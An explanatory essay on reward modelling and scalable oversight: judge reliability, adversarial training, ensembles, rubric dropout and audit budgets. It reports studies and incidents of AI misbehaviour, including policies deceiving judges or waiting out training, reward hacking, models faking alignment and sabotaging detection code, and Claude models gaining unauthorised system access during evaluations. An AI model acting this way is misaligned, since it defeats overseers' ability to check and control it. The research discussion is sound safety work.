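A stronger judge may slow the growth of errors. *RLSR* (2025) found that policies quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o resisted such attempts under various prompts. The paper suggests, optimistically, that judges may improve faster than the methods for exploiting them, at least in formal reasoning. This gives some support for using a judge much more capable than the policy, but a single-agent loop cannot do so because its judge and policy have the same ability by construction.

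Yang and colleagues argue that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on outside evidence. The collapses in self-training fit that argument, because the reward rose throughout and only a check against the answer key revealed the problem.

These experiments used quick verdicts, and none passed slow judgments through several rounds of reward-model training. The available numbers for such a chain come from a model of nested oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. The paper measures the gap in ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time against systems 400 points stronger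 than the original overseer, and less often against stronger ones.

Adding links makes each step easier but creates more places to fail, so the paper calculates the best number of links. For comparison, a chain of four independent steps that each succeed 85% of the time also works about 52% of the time. The paper's figures depend on how it models each contest, so they are a poor forecast for any particular training scheme, but they show that a chain with the best number of links can still be unreliable.

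## Can a policy trained on accurate rewards still behave badly?

The reward model learns from the slow scores, and the policy then learns from the reward model. Even if the slow scores are right and the reward model reproduces them exactly, the policy can still learn the wrong rule, because it learns only from outputs it produced during training. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes a different problem, in which the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar outputs.

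### Policies that earn the same reward

Suppose a policy drafts sale contracts, and in every training brief the client happens to be the buyer. Three different rules would earn full marks from a perfect reward model:

| Rule the policy has learned | Score when the client is the buyer (training) | Score when the client is the seller (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the client | 90 | 90 |
| Protect the buyer | 90 | 10 |
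| Protect the client, but only with clauses that suit buyers | 90 | 40 |

These rules earn the same reward in training, so which one the policy learns depends on what the starting policy already tended to do and on which rule is easiest for the network to learn. The reward model would give the buyer's rule a 10 on a seller's contract, but no such contract comes up in training.

The last two rules both fail sellers. The policy that knows only buyers' clauses writes the seller a weak contract, while the policy that protects the buyer writes a skilful contract that works against its own client. Christiano's scheme allows for the first failure but not the second, because he accepted that the trained agent might be incompetent on inputs unlike those in training but required it to stay benign there.

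That is a lower standard than doing good work everywhere. Christiano hoped that a concept such as deferring to human control would not become proportionally harder to learn as tasks became harder. Even so, in 2017 he thought the largest technical uncertainty in his scheme was whether developers could make agents robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general. The cycle depends on this because each policy helps judge its successor's work, which may look quite unlike anything the earlier policy saw in training.

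With more varied training data, the rules in the table would earn different average rewards. If 1% of the briefs came from sellers, the average reward for protecting the buyer would drop from 90 to 89.2, and training would start to favour protecting the client. But somebody has to think of including sellers, and briefs can differ in many other ways.

### Failures too rare to affect the average

Suppose a policy writes one ruinous contract in every million, and that contract scores 0 instead of 90. This lowers the average reward by 0.00009 points. A judge who reads 10,000 of the policy's contracts has a 1% chance of seeing a ruinous one. But if the policy drafts 100 million contracts after release, about a hundred will be ruinous.

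A harsher penalty only partly helps. Scoring a ruinous contract at minus one million would lower the average by a full point, but training can't correct the policy until it has written such a contract and the reward model has scored it. Testing is just as hard, because judges would have to check about three million contracts and find nothing wrong to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. At an hour per contract, this would take one person 1,500 years of work.

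Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They assume that a developer can reliably recognise a catastrophic output but can't feasibly check every output after release. For example, people might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in use.

In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler described two ways a policy that had learned to deceive its developers could pass training and fail later. It could wait for a clear sign that training was over, or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that a failure was unlikely in training but likely over a long deployment. Filan, the interviewer, suggested that such a policy might also steer events towards a situation it had never met in training and misbehave only there. Ziegler replied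 that the steering would itself be unacceptable behaviour, which the judge should catch. This defence therefore depends on the judge recognising the steering.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model fails and then train it on those inputs. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a simple stand-in for catastrophe, in a project that Christiano had proposed. A language model added one sentence to fan-fiction stories, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

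The first classifier trained on about 166,000 labelled examples. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to notice.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and people checked the labels.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words in a passage and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

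After all three rounds, the time contractors needed to find a new failure had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found tended to be milder, and more of them involved injuries that the text only implied. But the researchers could still construct blatant failures, partly because they searched differently from the contractors.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and the final one also missed 2. Both missed so few because they used a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This barely reduced the quality of the stories, because the generator could produce a replacement. It might reduce quality far more on a task where good outputs are scarce. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing",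 since the team had hoped for much higher reliability.

This classifier was small by today's standards, and its developers expected larger ones to do better. Four years later, tests before release still miss serious failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access.

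The Japanese technology site ITmedia's article *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that the models were instructed that there was no internet access. In one case, a real website had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's early analysis pointed to recklessness and to "motivated reasoning", a tendency to interpret contrary evidence to fit an initial assumption. Christiano's requirement was meant to exclude this kind of failure on an unusual input. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution.

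### Relaxed adversarial training

Some failures appear only on inputs that nobody can produce in advance. If a policy would misbehave only after reading genuine news from next year, no tester can show it that news today. Relaxed adversarial training drops the requirement to find an actual input. The judge instead estimates how likely the policy is to do something catastrophic, perhaps by inspecting its internal workings, and training pushes that estimate down. One way to write the objective is

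average slow score − λ × estimated probability of catastrophe

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 1,000 points and the judge puts the probability at 1%, the policy loses 10 points, even if it has never failed in training.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) analysed this technique in combination with approval-based amplification, a version of Christiano's cycle that uses the assisted judge's approval as the reward. Hubinger saw an advantage over occasional inspections because a penalty applied throughout training could stop deception from developing, whereas an inspection may come after a policy has become deceptive and begun to hide it.

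The policy may learn to pass the check without becoming safe. The judge's estimate is another proxy, and optimising it could produce a policy whose internals are harder to interpret. Hubinger thought that training on approval might make this problem worse than training by imitation would, because approval directly rewards a policy for fooling the judge. Such a policy might withhold facts during inspections or disguise how it wins approval. But he also thought that a policy trained to be useful to its judge might supply better information for the next inspection.

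Hubinger also suggested checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception. A myopic policy chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as the judge's approval of that output, and ignores later consequences, so it would have no reason to behave well now in order to misbehave after release. Rewarding one output at a time is compatible with myopia but doesn't guarantee it, so the judge would still need a way to verify it by inspecting the policy's internals. The estimates also use up slow judgments, and Hubinger expected relaxed adversarial training to need considerably more oversight than occasional inspections.

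### Turner's argument about reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training a policy on a reward usually does not make getting that reward the policy's goal. In the policy-gradient methods Turner had in mind, the reward changes how the policy behaves, but the policy need not represent the reward or aim at it.

In his example, someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the processes at work just before it, which are about recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because its training hasn't strengthened any thoughts about buttons.

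One objection is that training selects for policies that earn high reward, so it should produce policies that seek reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The contract example has the same structure, with buyers in place of red objects. Turner agreed that reward can become a policy's goal, but didn't expect it to be the main one.

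If Turner is right, an accurate reward gives less assurance of good behaviour than it seems to. A policy that aimed for a high slow score would try to write what a careful judge would approve of, even for a seller, but a policy that was only shaped by the score has whatever habits happened to earn it. However, a policy that doesn't have reward as its goal also has less reason to manipulate the judge. Turner concluded that developers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking their rewards strengthen.

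### Good answers with bad reasoning

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether a policy could learn to cheat from training data that contained no cheating. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote short programs after seeing a few tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating it as a special case, which counted as a hack.

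The researchers first told the model to pass the tests by any means, and it hacked 28% of the time. They kept only the programs that didn't hack, checking them with a language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without that instruction. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked more often than before training. When they kept the instruction during training, hacking fell.

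The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before each program. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. The model had learned to reason about passing tests without being asked, and this outweighed the effect of the honest programs. The same data reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training, but by less than ordinary training did.

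The researchers tested only one kind of programming task, and they trained the model to imitate selected outputs instead of using reinforcement learning. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They also hadn't tried training on the programs without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. A commenter pointed out that strengthening a written line of reasoning isn't the same as strengthening the computation that produced it, so the result supports only part of Turner's argument.

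Even with slow judgments, a score for the finished contract rewards whatever reasoning led to it. A slow judge has time to read that reasoning and could lower the score for it. But a policy penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave that reasoning out of the written trace while still behaving the same way. This is Hubinger's worry about optimising against an inspection.

### When errors in the reward spread

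Inaccurate rewards on one task can also affect behaviour in very different situations. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, Anthropic published a study in November 2025 of a model trained on real programming environments from Claude's development. The researchers gave the model hints about how to get reward without doing the task, and training then rewarded it for using them.

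The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that learned to cheat and also changed in ways that nobody had rewarded. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When asked to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. IBTimes UK gives a headline figure of 70% for how often the model hid dangerous intent, but that rate applies only to the tests used to measure it.

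Ordinary training on human feedback fixed part of the problem. The model seemed aligned in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the misalignment. Changing the training prompt worked better. When the prompt said that reward hacking was allowed, the model still learned to hack, but misalignment elsewhere fell dramatically. Strict warnings against hacking had the opposite effect. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to associate cheating with wider wrongdoing. Anthropic uses this method, called inoculation prompting, as a backstop in training Claude.

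Azarbal and colleagues collected outputs under an instruction to cheat, then trained the model on them without that instruction, which made the model cheat by default. Inoculation in effect does the reverse by putting permission to cheat in the training prompt and leaving it out afterwards. In both cases, what a model learns from an output depends on the accompanying instructions as well as the reward.

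Inoculation improves default behaviour more than worst-case behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models trained on insecure code, which can make a model broadly malicious. The inoculated models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily made them malicious. Telling them that they write secure code also did this to some degree. Anthropic also found that training for longer sometimes weakened the effect of inoculation.

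A follow-up study from August 2026 found that bad behavior spread more narrowly. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 of its real training environments that could be hacked, ITmedia reports. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attack outside systems and alter its own reward. It had done nothing comparable before this training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues therefore consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind the real incidents, though Anthropic says it isn't the only possible one. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring of 2026, it found problems such as hackable rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of them.

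But Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The 2025 model had become worse much more generally. The two studies used different starting models and different training, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

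The August model also complicates Turner's argument. Its behavior depended on whether a grader was present, so it looks much more like a policy that seeks reward than his robot does. Turner allowed for this possibility, writing that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is the one thing that many different tasks have in common. In 80 environments where cheating is rewarded, a policy can earn reward without doing the task well, but not without satisfying the grader. If that explanation is right, accurate rewards protect against this failure, because they give high scores only to good work. Accurate rewards would not help the seller in the contract example, whose case never came up in training.

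## Which remedies work, and how many slow judgments do they need?

Most remedies for over-optimisation need no extra slow judgments. Developers can limit how far the policy moves, make the reward more cautious, or build a reward model that is harder to exploit. These remedies mainly take more computing power. Developers still need slow judgments to train the reward model, refresh it, and check whether a remedy worked. None of these remedies would help the seller in the contract example, where the rewards were already accurate.

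### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty and early stopping both keep the policy close to the outputs that the reward model learned to score, but neither corrects the reward model's errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that a penalty on all movement away from the policy's starting point also discourages changes that developers can be confident are improvements. Setting the penalty requires slow judgments too, because the developer needs them to compare policies trained with different penalties.

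Early stopping uses more slow judgments. In one run in *Rubric Dropout*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward by checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to 1,000 separate questions. Sonnet's score, used as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. Tracking the gold score for 600 steps took about 30,000 assessments from Sonnet, which cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

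People could not supply that many slow scores. Between steps 400 and 600, the gold score averaged 28.2%, three points below the peak. Suppose a slow judge's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across answers. The developer would then need about 400 judgments per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop between two checkpoints. Twelve checkpoints would require about 4,700 judgments.

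Smaller checks take less work but miss more. With 100 judgments per checkpoint, the number Ye and Benton used when rubrics supplied the reward, the developer can reliably detect only drops of about six points or more. Noise also inflates the top checkpoint's score. If twelve equally good checkpoints each get 100 judgments, the best-looking one will seem about 2.4 points better than it is. The developer therefore needs fresh judgments to find out how good the chosen checkpoint is.

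### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. It protects against errors that differ between models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. To combine the rewards, they tried the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

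The table shows how these rules treat three invented contracts. The last column subtracts half the variance.

| Contract | Rewards from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed, fools one model | 3.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.0, −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Flawed, fools all five | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

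Averaging the five models' scores ranks the contract that one model overrates above the sound contract. The two cautious rules rank the sound contract first, but no rule catches the contract that all five models overrate.

In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation with either cautious rule. With small reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, or about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced over-optimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance.

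Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each into five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed about the outputs that best-of-n sampling selected. Reward models from a different pretraining run rated these outputs much lower than the reward model used to select them, while those from the same pretraining run also overrated them.

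Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat single models. But some flaws still earned high rewards from every member. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy.

The reason is simple to write down. Split the reward from model m into the slow score, an error that all the models share, and an error of its own:

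r_m = s + b + e_m

Two models' rewards differ only by e₁ − e₂, the difference between their individual errors. The shared error b cancels, so the models can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose the slow score s, the shared error b and each model's individual error e_m are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer picks the best of 100 outputs, the winner's expected slow score is about 1.4 with one model and 1.7 with the average of five. Infinitely many models would reach only 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the slow judge, so averaging can recover less than a third of the score lost by using one model in place of the slow judge.

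Reward models trained on the same slow scores also share the slow judge's mistakes, such as a loophole that the judge always overlooks.

Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people, which may be one reason they found more errors that ensembling could not remove.

Training on comparisons also doesn't fix the overall level of a model's rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the lowest of five models' rewards may therefore just come from the model whose rewards are lowest overall. They corrected this by training each model to make the two rewards in a pair add up to roughly zero. Models trained on numerical scores don't have this problem.

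An ensemble needs no extra labels, but scoring an output takes several times the computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that reduce this by sharing more among the members, either by having them use mostly the same network or by averaging their weights into a single model. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members that share more will also make more of the same mistakes.

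### Pessimism about the whole policy

The cautious rules above apply to one output at a time, while *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) applies caution to the policy as a whole. "Distillation" in the title means training a policy to match a reward model, which comes after copying a slow judge.

They start from the tilt formula, in which the difference in reward between two outputs fixes how much their relative odds change. Fisch and colleagues therefore skip reinforcement learning and train the policy on pairs of existing outputs to reduce

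average of ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β × log [ π(y₁ | x) π₀(y₂ | x) / (π(y₂ | x) π₀(y₁ | x)) ] )²

The reward model has to score each output only once, before training starts.

The pessimistic version uses a set of plausible reward models. It looks for the policy that improves most on the starting policy according to whichever reward model in the set is least favourable to it:

maximise over π the lowest value, over r in the set, of (average r under π − average r under π₀ − β × KL(π ‖ π₀))

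Suppose policy A gains 30 points under a reward model that scores long answers higher and loses 5 under one that doesn't, while policy B gains 10 under both. If their KL penalties are equal, the pessimistic choice is B.

A small set of reward models may not contain a good one, but a very large set will contain some model that penalises any change to the policy, so the policy will hardly change.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They selected 30,000 labelled pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. For the pessimistic set, they trained five reward models on subsets with different shares of longer winners, so the models would differ in how much they favoured length. Their methods did significantly better than two established ways of training directly on comparisons when the labels were biased, and about the same when they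 were unbiased.

This is evidence that pessimism can counter a known bias without new labels. But the researchers created the bias, so they knew which feature to vary. A developer who didn't suspect a length bias could easily train five reward models that all share it. The method also learns from a fixed collection of outputs, and its guarantee assumes the collection covers everything the policy might write.

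### Attacking the reward model first

A developer can also look for a reward model's blind spots before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with a second policy, the attacker:

1. They trained two reward models on the same comparisons in different orders.
2. The attacker learned by reinforcement to write outputs that the first model rated above the starting policy's average and the second rated very low.
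3. They kept only the outputs on which the two models disagreed far more than usual.
4. They paired each of these with an ordinary output, labelled the ordinary one as better, added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Before retraining, the attacker found an output for all 128 test prompts that the first model rated above average and the gold model rated about two standard deviations below average or worse. Training a policy far past its best point produced such an output only 1.3% of the time. The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading public reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high rewards to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. With retrained reward models, reinforcement learning could run for three times as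 many steps before reward hacking appeared.

The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that the attacker's output is the worse one. Bukharin and colleagues tested that assumption by correlating the two models' disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's outputs, where high disagreement went with low quality, but only −0.05 on ordinary outputs. A penalty on disagreement, like the variance rule above, may therefore add mostly noise until the policy starts producing strange outputs.

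A few slow judgments would make the assumption safer. If a judge checks 100 of the 1,000 new pairs and agrees with every label, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% are wrong. But the judge can't help with blind spots that both reward models share, because the attacker has no incentive to write outputs that expose them.

### Reasoning only when uncertain

Copies that write out their reasoning resist over-optimisation better than copies that answer immediately, but they are slow. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can do both. It reads two outputs and immediately gives a probability to each verdict, A or B. If the probabilities are close and the model also gives noticeable probability to irrelevant words, it writes out its reasoning before deciding.

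The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version, averaged over three benchmarks. The measured times are for a single graphics processor handling one comparison at a time.

| Mode | Accuracy | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Always immediate | 77.6% | 0.12 seconds |
| Always reasoning | 84.2% | 26.1 seconds |
| Reasoning when uncertain | 84.3% | 19.1 seconds |

The mixed mode loses no accuracy compared with constant reasoning and generates 22.5% fewer tokens. But at these speeds, a million comparisons would still take 220 days in the mixed mode, compared with 300 days with constant reasoning and about a day and a half in the immediate mode. Developers can shorten all three times by running many comparisons at once.

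The mixed mode also saves less time on harder material. It cut the time by 44% on RewardBench, which current models find fairly easy, but by only 9.5% on JudgeBench, which tests difficult factual and logical judgments. Outputs that take a person an hour to judge are probably more like those in JudgeBench.

Of 14,632 comparisons, the model judged 5,687 immediately, without reasoning. Only 214 of those verdicts were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of them. But these are fixed benchmark pairs. A policy in training will move towards outputs that the model confidently but wrongly prefers, and those verdicts never reach the reasoning stage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that confident mistakes can go uncorrected. A developer could reduce the risk by sending a random share of comparisons to the reasoning stage, however confident the model is.

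More reasoning doesn't always help, either. On JudgeBench, it corrected a wrong immediate verdict in 26% of cases and made a correct one wrong in 18%. Always choosing correctly between the immediate and reasoned verdicts would have given 90% accuracy instead of 73%. Training also took 20,000 labelled comparisons, so a developer with fewer slow judgments would need to add cheaper labels.

### Reading the policy's internal state

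A reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to keep it current by giving it the policy's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. A small added component combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, they retrained only this component and the scoring layer.

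With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers that adjusts for their length, from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The retraining was essential, because adding hidden states to a reward model that had not learned to use them cut the win rate to 24.4%, about as bad as adding random noise. Retraining the scoring layer without hidden states gave a win rate of 31.0%.

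This loop uses no slow scores. For each prompt, the reward model trains on the outputs it rated highest and lowest, treating them as a new winner and loser. If it rated a contract with an invented clause highest, the update strengthens that mistake. Another part of the training widens the gaps between rewards. This should help with the slow learning that Razin and colleagues linked to low reward variance, but it can also widen mistaken gaps.

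The comparison with random noise suggests that the hidden states carry new information, but they can't replace Ye and Benton's refreshes, which add new slow scores. Huang and colleagues found that answers improved, but they didn't test whether the reward model detects anything the policy conceals, as Christiano hoped a judge with access to the hidden states would.

### Changing the criteria at every step

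When a rubric supplies the reward, a policy can learn one easy way to satisfy a general criterion and use it on every prompt. For example, if the rubric rewards good organisation, the policy can open every answer with a list. *Rubric Dropout* proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step while keeping at least three criteria. It scores all answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so their rewards stay comparable.

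Dropping criteria makes the reward less steady for answers that depend on one criterion, without changing which answers do better on average. Suppose one answer beats the others by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an average advantage of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The paper suggests that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, though it presents the explanation as intuition.

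The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, after the undropped runs had started to decline.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
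| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the highest score a run reached, but it reduced the later decline. In the medical run described earlier, the peak was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could stop exactly at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout. But dropout makes stopping late less harmful, so a developer can use fewer slow scores to find the peak.

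Nearly every figure in the table comes from one training run, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The science results for the largest model are more convincing, because the gains of six to seven points are about twice the gap between those two runs.

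In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did even worse. Dropout also works less well when criteria nearly duplicate each other. If two criteria reward the same thing, dropping each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together gave further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain compares the grouped run with the weaker of the two repeated runs.

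For slow judgments, the method is suited only to rubric-based rewards, and some criteria are too important to drop. For example, a policy trained on contracts shouldn't spend half its training without a penalty for illegal clauses. The paper mentions protecting such criteria but did not test doing so.

### Choosing which outputs to judge

If slow judgments are scarce, it seems sensible to use them where the reward model is unsure. Uncertainty-Router, an earlier system that Wu and colleagues compare with their own model, works this way. A small reward model handles the clear cases, and a much stronger language model decides the uncertain ones within a fixed budget. A person who takes an hour to judge an output is too slow for the current training step, but developers could add the judgment to the next refresh of the reward model.

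Selecting examples by uncertainty has not been proven to help with slow judgments, and Ye and Benton found no gain when they chose examples for a grader's prompt in a similar way. It also misses outputs that the reward model confidently overrates, which do the most damage in training. A developer should therefore choose at least part of each batch at random from the policy's current outputs.

### A budget of 10,000 judgments

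Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 slow judgments of one hour each, and the judges write down their reasons. One reasonable division is:

| Use | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Training the first reward model | 4,000 |
| Three refreshes of 1,500 each | 4,500 |
| Ten checks of 100 outputs each | 1,000 |
| Final audit | 500 |

The first two amounts follow Ye and Benton's smallest full-trace copy, except that the first batch has 1,000 more judgments because too few traces can make a grader worse. This budget would probably fail if the judges recorded only scores, as Ye and Benton's score-only copies did even with far more labels.

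Their trace copies lasted 500 to 800 steps between refreshes, so the first reward model and three refreshes might support 2,000 to 3,200 steps. Ten evenly spaced checks would then come every 200 to 320 steps, often enough to notice a large decline but too rarely to locate the peak precisely.

The refreshes can also serve as checks if the developer compares the reward model's scores with the 1,500 new slow scores before retraining. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, this comparison measures the average copy error to within about 0.8 points, without requiring any more slow judgments.

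The audit has to use new outputs from the finished policy, and the developer can't use it to train or choose between policies. Suppose 1% of the policy's contracts contain a serious failure that the slow judge can recognise. An audit of 500 will find five on average, with a standard error of

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 500) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points

About 93% of such audits would find between two and nine failures. If the audit finds five, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The developer learns that failures are uncommon but can't tell a policy that fails once in 300 contracts from one that fails once in 45. If the audit finds none, the failure rate is probably below 0.6%.

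Greater precision requires many more judgments. Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 6,100, well over half the budget. Distinguishing a policy that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2% would take about 2,300 for each policy.

Choosing carefully which outputs to audit can make the estimate more precise. Suppose disagreement between reward models flags 5% of contracts, and these contain 80% of the failures. The developer audits 150 flagged contracts and 350 others, then weights each group by its true share of the policy's output. The standard error falls to 0.28 points, as if the developer had audited about 1,300 contracts at random. If the flag is useless, the standard error is still only 0.51 points, so the developer risks losing little precision.

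An audit by the slow judge can't reveal failures that the judge doesn't recognise. To estimate how many it misses, the developer could take 50 judgments from the checks and use them on contracts with planted flaws. If the judge catches 45, it misses about 10% of flaws like these, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 22%. A measured failure rate of 1% would then correspond to a true rate of about 1.1%, provided the policy's own flaws are no harder to spot than the planted ones.
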